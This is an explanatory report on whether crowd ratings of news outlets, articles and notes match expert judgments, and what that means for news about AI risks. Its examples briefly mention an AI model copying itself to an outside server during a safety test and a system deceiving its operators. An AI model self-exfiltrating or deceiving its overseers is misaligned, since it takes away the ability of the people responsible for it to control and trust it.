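# Can crowdsourced source ratings improve public understanding of AI risk news?

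## What crowds are asked to rate, and what AI risk news is

Crowdsourced credibility rating means asking large numbers of ordinary people to judge whether a piece of news, or the outlet behind it, deserves trust. For most of the past decade, some of the largest social media companies paid professionals to do this. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began working with fact-checking organisations in December 2016. When they judged a post false, Facebook attached their fact-check and showed the post to fewer people, as Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo recount in *Community Notes* (2025). The fact-checkers struggled to keep up with the volume of posts, and critics accused them of bias. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, repeated that accusation and announced that users would replace the fact-checkers in the United States.

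The case for having users rate sources rests on the wisdom of crowds. If a thousand people make errors in different directions, averaging their judgments largely cancels those errors, but it doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

News about AI risks looks like a hard case for crowdsourced source ratings. Few readers know how AI systems work. The companies that build these systems hold much of the evidence about incidents, and experts disagree about what the incidents mean.

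### Outlets, articles and notes

People speak of crowd rating as one activity, but it covers at least three.

A *source rating* is a score for how far readers can trust a news outlet as a whole. The technology magazine Wired, for example, would have the same score for an investigation of a chatbot's failures and for a phone review. Source ratings take little work to produce because one score covers thousands of articles. But they don't help a reader spot a bad article about AI in a generally careful magazine.

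An *item rating* is a score for the accuracy or credibility of one article, headline or claim. For example, raters might use a scale from 1 to 7 to say how accurate they think a headline is when it reports that an AI model copied itself to an outside server during a safety test. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* calls rating single articles a "substantially harder, and much more practically useful" problem. Raters may already know an outlet's reputation, but they may be seeing a new article's claim for the first time.

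A *note* is a short correction or piece of context, with a source, that users attach to a post. Under a post announcing that the same AI model had "escaped", a note might explain that its developer had set up the test, and link to the developer's report. Users both write notes and rate whether they are helpful, which is different from rating whether the post is true. A rater may think a note is accurate and still mark it unhelpful because the tone is snide or the post was an obvious joke. So a study finding that people rate outlets well is only weak evidence that they would rate notes well.

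### Community Notes and its imitators

The best-known system of notes is Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter). The company started it as Birdwatch in January 2021 with a small group of American users, and began showing the best-rated notes directly under posts in November 2022, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 study by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. By March 2026, the Community Notes enrolment file listed 1.4 million participants.

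New contributors to X's Community Notes can only rate notes at first, and earn the right to write them by helping five notes reach a verdict. To write a note, a contributor picks a post they consider misleading and explains what is wrong or missing, usually with a link. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful and tick their reasons, such as good sources or neutral language. The note stays hidden from ordinary readers until enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, a rule known as *bridging*, so a majority is not enough. Without that agreement, the note keeps the status "Needs More Ratings". The status usually locks after two weeks. X does not edit notes, and the post underneath stays up unless it breaks the site's rules. Once a helpful note has been visible for 24 hours, people who liked, reposted or replied to the post get a notification,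 as Engadget reported in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive a Community Note* (2026). X began letting people submit notes by automated means in July 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Human contributors rate those notes in the same way.

Other platforms have copied the model. YouTube piloted a similar feature in June 2024, and Meta launched its own version in April 2025, based on X's open-source algorithm (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, *The trust-consensus paradox*, 2025). Under the rules on Meta's *Community Notes* page (updated September 2026), a note can be up to 500 characters long and must link to a source, and a contributor's ratings count only after they have submitted ten. Meta still runs the full system only in the United States. It is testing the system in sixteen Latin American countries, where it plans to drop its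 professional fact-checkers if it becomes confident that notes work.

Under its old programme, Meta showed a post to fewer people if fact-checkers rated it false. It doesn't limit the distribution of posts with notes, so notes have to work mainly by changing what people do after reading them.

TikTok gave its crowd a smaller role, keeping its fact-checking programme alongside its crowdsourced one, Footnotes. Presser, the company's head of operations, announced in *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US* (2025) that Footnotes was opening to American users on 30 July 2025, with nearly 80,000 qualified contributors and its own bridging rule.

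### How researchers judge success

Researchers usually judge a crowd's accuracy against an *expert benchmark*, meaning the judgments of fact-checkers, journalists or scientists on the same material. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) reuses one such benchmark, in which eight professional fact-checkers rated how much they trusted 60 websites: 20 mainstream outlets, 22 that gave hyperpartisan coverage of real facts, and 18 that produced fake news. A benchmark like this is still a set of opinions. Its reliability depends on the experts' access to the facts, and it becomes hard to use when they disagree.

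For readers, the usual measure is *discernment*, the gap between how much people believe or share true items and how much they believe or share false ones. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) computes it as a difference of two proportions:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Discernment is the percentage of true headlines a reader believes minus the percentage of false ones, and it can be calculated for sharing in the same way. If a reader believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, discernment is 40 points. If a warning campaign then makes this reader suspicious of everything and the figures drop to 50% and 10%, discernment is still 40 points, because both fell by the same amount. A study that measured only belief in false headlines would show a drop of two thirds, and the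 campaign would look successful.

People may be too sceptical of true news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental papers with 194,438 participants and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. The difference was small, about a third of a standard deviation, but it suggests there is more room to improve people's acceptance of true news than their rejection of false news.

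Rating schemes might aim at any of three outcomes, and success at one does not guarantee the others.

*Sharing less falsehood* is a matter of behaviour, and people often share without thinking about accuracy. In the experiments reported in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, participants were far worse at telling true headlines from false ones when asked whether they would share them than when asked whether they were accurate. Having participants first rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline nearly tripled their discernment in sharing. An intervention can therefore improve what people share without teaching them anything new.

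Accuracy questions measure *believing more truth*. In a typical experiment, participants see a headline, perhaps with a picture, and judge its accuracy with a yes or no or a rating on a short scale.

*Understanding* requires more than correctly judging whether a headline is true. The reader must also know what happened, how sure anyone is, and what is in dispute. A reader could get full marks for discernment by marking the headline "AI system deceived its operators" as true, yet imagine a commercial product deceiving its customers when the event took place in an artificial test. The gap between belief and understanding may be wide for AI news because so much depends on circumstances that a headline leaves out.

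### What AI risk news consists of

The fullest picture of what AI risk news covers comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and summarise the harms each one reported. That left 12,385 articles from 105 outlets. The model then sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. Its results agreed well with the researchers' own coding on a sample of 300.

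Adding up their counts for all six countries gives this order:

| Risk category | What it includes | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | job losses, inequality, concentrated power, energy use | 36% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks, fraud | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | biased decisions, hateful content | 20% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability | 19% |
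| Misinformation | false output, loss of a shared reality | 19% |
| Privacy and security | leaked personal data, hacked AI systems | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction | over-reliance, loss of human control over decisions | 9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several risks. American outlets supplied nearly two thirds of the sample, so they dominate the totals. Misuse was the most commonly reported risk in four of the six countries (the United Kingdom, India, Australia and Israel). In South Africa, 45% of articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, compared with 25% in Israel, though each of those two countries contributed fewer than 300 articles.

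The most relevant news here concerns *AI safety incidents*, meaning events, in use or in testing, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm that its operators did not intend. Many of these would fall under system safety and failures, a category that makes up at most a fifth of the coverage and also includes complaints that chatbots are unreliable or hard to interpret. Official definitions differ. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm. This includes deliberate fraud but excludes a near miss in a laboratory. The OECD's monitor of press reports shows that incidents are getting more media attention, though their share of all AI news has fallen.

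Coverage also varied with political leaning. Allaham and colleagues sorted the American outlets using bias ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates whole outlets. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36% of articles from right-wing outlets and 25% from left-wing ones, but the two sides focused on different victims. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour. The right-wing figures warrant caution because they rest on under 6% of the American articles, and five websites supplied more than nine tenths of those. About a quarter came from NewsBusters, which exists to accuse the media of liberal bias and makes the same accusation against AI.

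The researchers saw no politicised language in coverage of system safety, but outlets differed on what the danger was. Left-wing outlets wrote about weak products, such as ChatGPT guardrails that users could easily break, while right-wing outlets wrote about human extinction and loss of control. Such differences could feed a *framing dispute*, in which people agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. For example, two readers may accept every detail of an incident, but one says that the model "went rogue" while the other blames careless operators. There is no obvious way to capture that disagreement in an accuracy score.

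Allaham and colleagues argue that the press leans towards tangible social harm, while research often focuses on technical failure. Their rankings support this only loosely. Misuse ranks third among the risks in the research documents behind the MIT repository and second in the news. Misinformation ranks last of seven in the research and fifth in the news, just seven articles behind system safety. The percentages behind these rankings are hard to compare, because a paper that classifies AI risks will name many of them, while a news story will name one or two.

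The sample is also incomplete. The researchers could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, and they stopped collecting articles in October 2024, before the incidents of July 2026.

### The argument for crowd ratings

The case that crowd ratings could improve public understanding of AI risk news depends on five premises:

1. Lay people's ratings match those of experts.
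2. They do so despite partisanship and attempts at manipulation.
3. The ratings reach readers in time.
4. Readers who see the ratings believe or share more accurately.
5. All of this holds for AI safety incidents.

If any one of these fails, the benefit is lost. A flawless note helps very few people if it appears after nearly everyone has read the post. Fast notes are also little use if only a handful of misleading posts ever get one, so *coverage*, the share of misleading posts that receive a visible note, matters as well as timing. These conditions may all hold for one kind of rating but not for another. A source rating can be in place before a story is published, while a note has to wait for someone to write it and for others to agree.

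AI safety incidents need a separate premise because researchers have mostly tested news on other subjects. Of the 303 results that Pfänder and Altay pooled, 196 concerned political news, 54 concerned Covid-19, and the rest concerned topics such as health, economics and history. Even if all five premises hold, they establish only that readers believe or share news more accurately. Showing that those readers also understand an incident, including what remains uncertain about it, requires separate evidence.

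## Do lay ratings of news outlets match expert ratings?

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would survey its users about news outlets and use the answers to help decide which outlets to promote in the News Feed, the ranked stream of posts that each user sees. Zuckerberg said that "having the community determine which sources are broadly trusted would be most objective", according to Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018). The plan prompted much of the research on whether lay people and experts agree about news outlets.

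BuzzFeed News published Facebook's entire two-question survey in *This Is Facebook's News Survey*. "Do you recognize the following websites" took a yes or no. "How much do you trust each of these domains?" had five possible answers, from "entirely" to "not at all". According to The Next Web, Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said on Twitter that Facebook picked new people at random each day and that nobody could volunteer. By "broadly trusted" he meant trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits. According to Nieman Lab (2018), the answers would weigh heavily for publishers that Facebook had data on and would not count for the rest.

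Many journalists disliked Facebook's plan for a news trust survey. The BBC's *Facebook's news trust survey comprises just two questions* quotes Sarah Frier of Bloomberg, who compared the survey to one measuring brand awareness. According to Walsh's *Crowdsourced ratings of online news quality may actually work*, a reporter asked David Rand, a psychologist who studies misinformation, for his opinion of the plan. Rand began listing reasons why it was terrible, then realised that he could test it. He and his colleague Gordon Pennycook put a survey together that night.

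### Two surveys of sixty outlets

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked two groups of Americans Facebook's two questions about 60 news outlets. The outlets were split roughly evenly between mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news sites, and the hyperpartisan sites included Breitbart on the right and Daily Kos on the left. The first group was 1,010 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The second was 970 people recruited later through the survey company Lucid, and it resembled the country in age, gender, ethnicity and region.

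Democrats and Republicans trust different outlets, so a plain average would depend on how many of each happened to take part. Pennycook and Rand therefore averaged each party's ratings separately and gave the two averages equal weight:

balanced score = (average among Democrats + average among Republicans) ÷ 2

MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the party averages from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 (no trust) to 5 (complete trust). The last column below shows the formula's results for these averages.

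| Outlets | Democrats | Republicans | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News alone | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Trust was low in both parties, and only the Republican score for Fox News reaches 3 ("somewhat") in this table. But after Pennycook and Rand balanced the scores, every mainstream outlet rated higher than every hyperpartisan and fake news site in both surveys, except the online magazine Salon in the first. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren't great at judging news sources* (2019) reported that the pattern also held among the most ideological participants.

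Partisanship affected ratings less than critics of Facebook's plan had feared. On a scale from 0 to 1, Republicans rated CNN 0.34 and Breitbart 0.27, although President Trump was attacking CNN at the time. Democrats rated Fox News 0.34 and Crooks and Liars, a liberal site, 0.19. These figures come from CJR's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019).

Pennycook and Rand compared the balanced lay scores with the eight fact-checkers' ratings. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Rand told Walsh it was the highest correlation he had ever got from an experiment.

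Democrats' ratings were closer to the fact-checkers' than Republicans' were. Republicans differed more because they distrusted mainstream outlets that the fact-checkers trusted, not because they trusted fake news sites.

### Why people who know a site can be worse raters

When Pennycook and Rand excluded trust ratings from people who didn't recognise an outlet, the crowd in their data became much worse at separating good outlets from bad ones. Facebook had intended to exclude these ratings because Mosseri thought it wasn't worth asking people about outlets they didn't recognise.

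Most people who know a fake news site know it because they like that kind of content. In the surveys, roughly 15% of respondents recognised the hyperpartisan sites and 9% the fake ones, and those who did trusted them far more than other respondents did. Among Republicans who knew the outlets they were rating, the order reversed, with hyperpartisan sites scoring 0.45 and mainstream outlets 0.40. Democrats still rated mainstream outlets higher, by 0.57 to 0.38, according to CJR.

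For example, suppose 1,000 people rate a fake news site on the five-point scale. Suppose also that the 90 who know it give it 3.5 on average, and the 910 who have never heard of it give it 1.5. With everyone included, the site scores (90 × 3.5 + 910 × 1.5) ÷ 1,000 = 1.68. Under Facebook's rule it scores 3.5, which is higher than the average that either party gave mainstream outlets.

So a rater who has never heard of a site still contributes useful information, because large and reputable outlets tend to be well known. But this also means that the crowd's score partly measures fame. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, a follow-up experiment with 89 outlets, found that participants trusted mainstream outlets 0.74 points more than the others on the five-point scale. When the researchers adjusted for whether people recognised each outlet, the gap shrank to 0.34 points. Recognition therefore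 accounts for more than half of the crowd's apparent skill at telling the two groups apart, though a real difference remains.

Lay ratings can put good outlets that few people know at a disadvantage. Rand told Nieman Lab that counting everyone's ratings would be "pretty good at keeping bad sites out" but would also keep out good ones, while counting only ratings from people who know an outlet would let in both. Facebook could have given partial weight to ratings from people unfamiliar with an outlet. Rand preferred to show people a random sample of an outlet's articles before they rated it, which would take more time and money.

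It is hard to know what Facebook did with this advice, because by January 2019 it had published neither the trust scores nor any measurement of their effects. It had said little more than that it boosted broadly trusted outlets in the News Feed.

### Where the agreement comes from

A correlation of 0.90 sounds as if the crowd could stand in for the fact-checkers. It depends heavily, though, on which outlets are in the sample. Imagine six outlets, which lay people and experts both score from 1 to 5:

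| Outlet | Lay score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 |
| F | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both columns average 2.75. Multiplying each outlet's differences from that average in the two columns, then adding the six products, gives 17.875. Perfect agreement would have given 18.875, the sum of the squared differences in either column. The correlation is the first total divided by the second, or about 0.95. (If the two columns had different sums of squares, the divisor would be the square root of their product.)

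Without the three bad outlets, the correlation is −1, because the crowd rates E best and D worst, while the experts rate D best and E worst. The overall correlation was high because both groups recognised that A, B and C were bad, which hid their complete disagreement about D, E and F.

Pennycook and Rand acknowledged that the agreement between lay people and fact-checkers in their surveys was "largely driven" by low scores for hyperpartisan and fake news sites, and that the two groups disagreed much more about mainstream outlets, as Nieman Lab noted. Low scores were likely to drive the agreement because two thirds of the outlets were hyperpartisan or fake news sites, and the fact-checkers gave 80% of all 60 outlets a score below 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

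Lay ratings look more divided when a survey contains mostly well-known outlets. *U.S. Media and Perceptions of Disinformation Risk* (van Es, 2021) reports a YouGov survey in which just over 1,000 informed American readers each assessed up to ten of 63 outlets. The Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit that rates the risk of disinformation on news sites, commissioned the survey. The larger the share of left-leaning readers who considered an outlet accurate, the smaller the share of right-leaning readers who did. Fox News was the most extreme case, with 93% of right-leaning respondents and no left-leaning respondents calling its coverage accurate. The two groups had no outlet in common among their top five.

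These percentages are rough because each person rated at most ten of the 63 outlets. Each outlet therefore received about 160 ratings on average, and fewer within each political group. The survey also asked about accuracy rather than trust. Still, it shows the limits of equal weighting. If half the raters think an outlet is excellent and half think it is terrible, the balanced score puts it in the middle, next to outlets that everyone finds mediocre. The overall accuracy ranking also put Judicial Watch, a conservative campaigning group, fourth, ahead of Reuters and the *New York Times*.

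Lay raters can also fail to distinguish between mainstream outlets by trusting nearly all of them. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), non-expert annotators marked about 95% of mainstream news media as trustworthy. The researchers considered this an overestimate and attributed it to the outlets' popularity. The Republicans in Pennycook and Rand's surveys erred in the other direction, but neither uniformly high nor uniformly low scores help a reader choose between two newspapers.

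Pennycook and Rand's proposal took account of this weakness. They suggested that platforms use the scores in a "non-linear concave fashion", so that a difference between two scores near the bottom of the scale would change an outlet's visibility much more than the same difference near the top. Platforms would make the least trusted sites much less visible and treat the others more or less alike. The evidence supports this use of source ratings much better than it supports using them to rank good newspapers.

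### Whether experts agree with one another

The crowd's disagreement with experts about mainstream outlets matters less if the experts also disagree with each other. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and concluded that experts broadly agree on which outlets are better. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. One set was the fact-checkers' scores for the 60 outlets. Others came from organisations that rate thousands of websites, such as NewsGuard, which scores them on nine journalistic criteria.

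The correlation of 0.90 between lay people's ratings and the fact-checkers' is therefore higher than the correlation between any two of these expert sets. This is probably because so many of the 60 outlets were obviously bad, which made agreement easy, rather than because the public understands fact-checkers better than other experts do.

Experts also part ways near the top. Here are three American newspapers, with each set of ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

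| Newspaper | Fact-checkers | Ad Fontes Media | Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| *USA Today* | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The fact-checkers and Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically mixed panels rate individual articles, ranked the three papers in exactly opposite orders. This may be partly because Ad Fontes assesses bias as well as reliability, while the fact-checkers only rated how much they trusted each outlet. Three newspapers are too few to prove much, but they show that experts can disagree about respectable outlets, in which case a crowd can't match one group of experts without contradicting the other.

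A platform that used a cut-off score to label outlets "reliable" or "unreliable" would also get very different results depending on whose ratings it used. NewsGuard treats a score below 60 out of 100 as a warning sign, and many researchers use the same threshold. On the rescaled scores, 80% of the outlets that the fact-checkers rated fall below 60, but only 29% of those that Ad Fontes rated do, partly because the two lists contain different outlets.

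Lin and colleagues combined the sets of expert ratings into one score for each of 11,520 websites. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* later used a similar approach to cover 24,000 sites across more than 100 countries. Outlets are far fewer than posts and change slowly, and experts have already rated many of them, which weakens the argument that only a crowd can keep up with the volume of news. A crowd that rates sources has to offer something besides scale, such as legitimacy with people who distrust the experts.

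### Raters who know that their scores count

People answering an academic survey have little reason to lie, but once a platform acts on their answers, partisans can promote friendly outlets by claiming to trust them. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) tested whether people would do this. The 984 American participants each saw 30 outlets, ten from each of the three classes. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that they would share the overall results with Facebook, with the goal of showing more people content from the sites that scored well.

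Warning people that their answers would count made almost no difference to the crowd's accuracy. Mainstream outlets still scored higher than the others, and their lead changed by about 0.02 points, well within chance. The balanced scores correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.868 without the warning and 0.877 with it. Among Democrats, the correlation was about 0.89 in both conditions. Among Republicans, it was 0.73 without the warning and 0.69 with it, a fall too small to distinguish from chance.

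Some participants seem to have voted strategically. The average gap between the two parties' scores for the same outlet grew slightly when people knew the ratings mattered, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The extra partisanship was about equal on both sides, so it cancelled out in the balanced score. If Republicans add 0.2 to an outlet's score for political reasons and Democrats subtract 0.2 for political reasons, the balanced score does not change.

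That protection depends on the two sides being equally motivated and on who gets to rate. Epstein and colleagues invited their participants, as Facebook said it would, so nobody could recruit supporters to take part. Rand warned that an open system would be easy to manipulate, and imagined the comedian Trevor Noah asking his viewers every night to vote for the credibility of *The Daily Show*. People might also try harder to influence a survey run by Facebook. The experiment provides good evidence about ordinary individuals in a random sample, but little evidence about organised campaigns.

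### Evidence from other countries

The experiment by Epstein and colleagues also replicated the original finding in the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Are news outlets viewed in the same way by experts*, which covers 23 European countries, compared experts' assessments of outlets' accuracy in 2017 with the public's trust in the same outlets in 2018 and found a correlation of 0.78.

That is lower than the American 0.90 but may be more impressive, because the comparison covers public service media, commercial television, newspapers and digital-born brands, with no separate class of fake news sites to raise the correlation. Some of the agreement still comes from differences between these types. The Reuters Institute reports that, on average, both the public and the experts put public service media first and digital-born brands last. Europeans may therefore know that their public broadcaster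 is more reliable than a news website without being able to rank several websites. The study also compares trust with accuracy, which are related but not identical.

In 2018 Nic Newman, who writes the Reuters Institute's annual report on digital news, warned the BBC that Facebook's survey could favour long-established brands over newer online rivals. The low position of digital-born brands is consistent with that warning. A rating system that rewards recognition would disadvantage newer outlets even if they were just as accurate, though they may be less accurate, as the European experts thought.

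### What outlet scores can do for AI risk news

The surveys asked about general news outlets, so we can only infer how well crowds would rate sources of AI news. They suggest that crowds would usefully give low ratings to sites that invent stories. If an unknown website reports that a chatbot has taken over a power station, a low rating would be a fair warning. But much AI risk news comes from mainstream outlets, the trade press, newsletters and AI companies' own blogs, and crowd ratings are likely to be poor guides to these.

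Specialist publications would score poorly because few raters know them. In Epstein and colleagues' experiment, participants recognised only about 30% of the outlets they saw, and they would probably recognise an AI safety newsletter much less often. Suppose 2% of raters know the newsletter and give it 4.5, while everyone else gives it 1.5, as they did the imaginary fake news site earlier. Its score is 0.02 × 4.5 + 0.98 × 1.5 = 1.56, below the fake site's 1.68. The newsletter scores lower because fewer people have heard of it, although its readers rate it much higher than the fake site's readers rate theirs. Facebook's rule of counting only raters who know an outlet would fix this, but it would also give a high score to a crank's newsletter if its readers rated it as highly.

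What counts as the outlet may also be unclear. Rating sets usually score website domains, and Lin and colleagues left medium.com, wordpress.com, blogspot.com and youtube.com out of their analysis because people don't normally consider them news sites. Each site hosts many unrelated authors, so an AI researcher's careful analysis and someone else's fantasy could share a domain, and a single score for that domain would be meaningless.

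A developer that blogs about an incident involving its own model has an interest in how the story looks. A reader could reasonably trust the company's dates and technical details but doubt its explanation of who was at fault, and a single trust score can't express that difference. The company's employees, customers and critics may also have strong feelings about it, and balancing Democrats and Republicans among the raters doesn't ensure that those groups' biases cancel out.

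Trust also varies by subject. The American readers in van Es's survey turned to different outlets for news about politics, health and the environment. A newspaper with excellent political reporters may have nobody who can understand a technical report on an AI model, yet its political reputation would carry over to its AI stories.

Even a perfectly accurate source rating would miss differences between stories in the same outlet. In 2018 scientists at Health Feedback, a fact-checking network, assessed ten of the year's most popular health articles and rated three very low. Nieman Lab reported that two of these came from websites of dubious origin and the third was a book extract in the *Guardian*. The *Guardian* scores well in the expert sets, so its source rating would have reassured readers who needed a warning about the extract. Conversely, poor websites often republish sound reports from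 agencies such as the Associated Press.

The quality of an outlet's coverage of AI incidents can also vary. A newspaper might run a careful report on a safety test one day and a misleading column about it the next, and both would carry the outlet's score.

Epstein and colleagues suggested that platforms could avoid some of these problems by asking people to judge the accuracy of individual articles without naming the outlet, then averaging the results into a score for each outlet. An obscure newsletter would no longer be rated lower because people hadn't heard of it. But this only works if lay people can tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones without knowing the source.

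## Do lay ratings of articles and claims match expert ratings?

People who rate an article without seeing its publisher can't rely on the outlet's reputation. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Pennycook, Rand and two colleagues tested how much that matters by showing the publisher's web domain to only half of their participants.

### Headlines that Facebook had flagged

The researchers wanted articles like those a platform would send to fact-checkers. Facebook gave them 796 links that its algorithms had selected because the articles covered civic or health topics, looked likely to be misleading or were spreading widely. The researchers removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening lines, then picked 207 of the rest at random.

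In one study, 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each read the headline and opening lines of 20 articles, rated them on seven scales related to accuracy, and labelled each one true, misleading, false or "can't tell". Three professional fact-checkers did the same for all 207 articles, but researched them online first.

All three fact-checkers chose the same label for 49% of the articles, and they chose three different labels for 9%. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings was 0.62 overall and 0.56 for political articles. The researchers used this level of agreement as the benchmark for the crowd.

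When participants could see the publisher, the average of eight lay ratings, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly different from the 0.62 benchmark. With 22 ratings per article, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above the benchmark. Hiding the publisher lowered the crowd's correlations by only 0.03 to 0.06, which is encouraging for rating articles without naming the outlet.

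The crowd did better on articles where the fact-checkers agreed. Given one article that the fact-checkers considered true and one that they didn't, someone guessing would give the true one a higher score half the time. A crowd of 26 did so at least 90% of the time among articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and 74% to 78% of the time among the others.

These results are about averages, since individual participants often misjudged headlines. When the researchers dropped the half of the participants who knew less about politics, the rest needed only about half as many ratings to reach the benchmark. But a crowd of 26 knowledgeable people did no better than a mixed crowd of 26, so the less knowledgeable participants' errors seem to have largely cancelled out. Ten ratings of an article cost about 90 cents.

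Facebook supplied the articles, and the researchers couldn't inspect how it selected them. Facebook was promoting its own crowdsourcing scheme at the time, so it may have chosen easy ones. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on headlines that other researchers had chosen, the crowd did substantially better, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than the material usually used in experiments.

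### Articles less than three days old

A group at New York University got less encouraging results with fresh news. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) describes the study, which the pair ran with William Godel and others. Each day the group took the most popular new article from each of three sets of low-quality websites: one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one with no clear slant. They sent each article to about 90 American adults and to professional fact-checkers from major news outlets. Everyone had 48 hours to respond, so all ratings came within 72 hours of publication. The group collected 12,883 lay ratings of 135 articles.

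Fact-checking organisations had usually not yet examined such recent stories, so the researchers treated the most common verdict among their own fact-checkers as the right answer. A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds of ordinary people matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, whether drawn at random or balanced politically. Crowds made up only of people with high political knowledge reached 64%.

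The researchers also used machine learning to combine the ratings in more complicated ways. Most of these methods brought no improvement, but the best two reached 68% on a set of articles where the fact-checkers' benchmark was 69.4%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Facebook's selection of articles included mainstream outlets, while the New York group used only articles from sites known for publishing false stories. Sanderson and Tucker mention preliminary research in which people judged mainstream news much better than news from low-quality sites. The New York participants also received whole articles rather than headlines and opening lines, which may have changed their judgments.

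The timing of the ratings may matter more. Many of the articles from Facebook were months or years old when people rated them. By then, other outlets had often confirmed or debunked the stories, and participants could have heard the outcome. The New York participants judged stories while the facts were still coming out.

The two teams also scored experts and crowds differently. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker with only one other. An average is easier to predict because some of the fact-checkers' quirks cancel out. If three fact-checkers correlate with one another at 0.62, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with their average will correlate at only about 0.57 with any one of them. So the crowd's apparent win came from the scoring. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or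 Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point out that the crowd did slightly worse than a single fact-checker in a like-for-like comparison.

When the New York study scored a single fact-checker, it had to leave that person out of the panel that set the right answer. A smaller panel gives a less stable verdict, which probably made the fact-checker look worse. But the study also counted a tie among four fact-checkers as "not misinformation", which may have made the fact-checker look better. The gap could also be due to chance, because a percentage based on 135 articles has a margin of error of about eight points.

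The studies' findings are therefore more consistent than they first appear. A crowd performed almost as well as one fact-checker on older stories but fell further short on new ones, though nobody has measured that gap precisely.

### Letting raters search for evidence

Resnick and colleagues collected new ratings of 368 articles from the two studies. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of three tasks. The first group only opened each article and rated how misleading it was on a scale from 1 to 7. The second group also searched for evidence and pasted a link to the best they found. The third group reviewed links that the second had submitted, including the most popular among liberals and among conservatives. Each article received 54 ratings per task, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives. Facebook funded the work, and Resnick was a paid consultant to the company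 when the workers rated the articles in March 2020.

Four experienced journalists also rated the articles. To make the comparison fair, the researchers scored each panel of lay people or journalists on how well its average rating predicted the ratings of a journalist outside the panel. The table shows how many lay raters it took to match panels of one, two and three journalists, rounded up to the next whole number.

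| Task | To match one journalist | To match two | To match three | Correlation between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 8 | more than 54 | more than 54 | 0.82 |
| Search for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Review others' links | 4 | 14 | more than 54 | 0.90 |

Looking at evidence made the crowd more accurate and less partisan. Liberals and conservatives agreed most when they reviewed other people's links, but large crowds did better when each person searched alone. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who looked at the same few links made the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

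Some of the benefit of searching may have arisen because the workers who stayed for the search task were more careful to begin with. That task deterred more workers than the reading task did, and more of them failed its test of the instructions. The researchers had to assign 2,185 workers to the search task to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 to get 623 for the reading task.

The new ratings also help explain the poor results in New York. When Resnick and colleagues looked only at the articles from fringe sites in the New York collection, 19 or more lay raters still beat a panel of three journalists, so the articles themselves were not too hard for a crowd. But this time people rated them weeks or months after publication, when a search could turn up follow-up reports and fact-checks. None of these studies compared crowds doing the same task on the first day and months later, so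 the effect of time remains an inference. This possible effect is worrying for news of AI incidents, because an early search might find little beyond the developer's own account.

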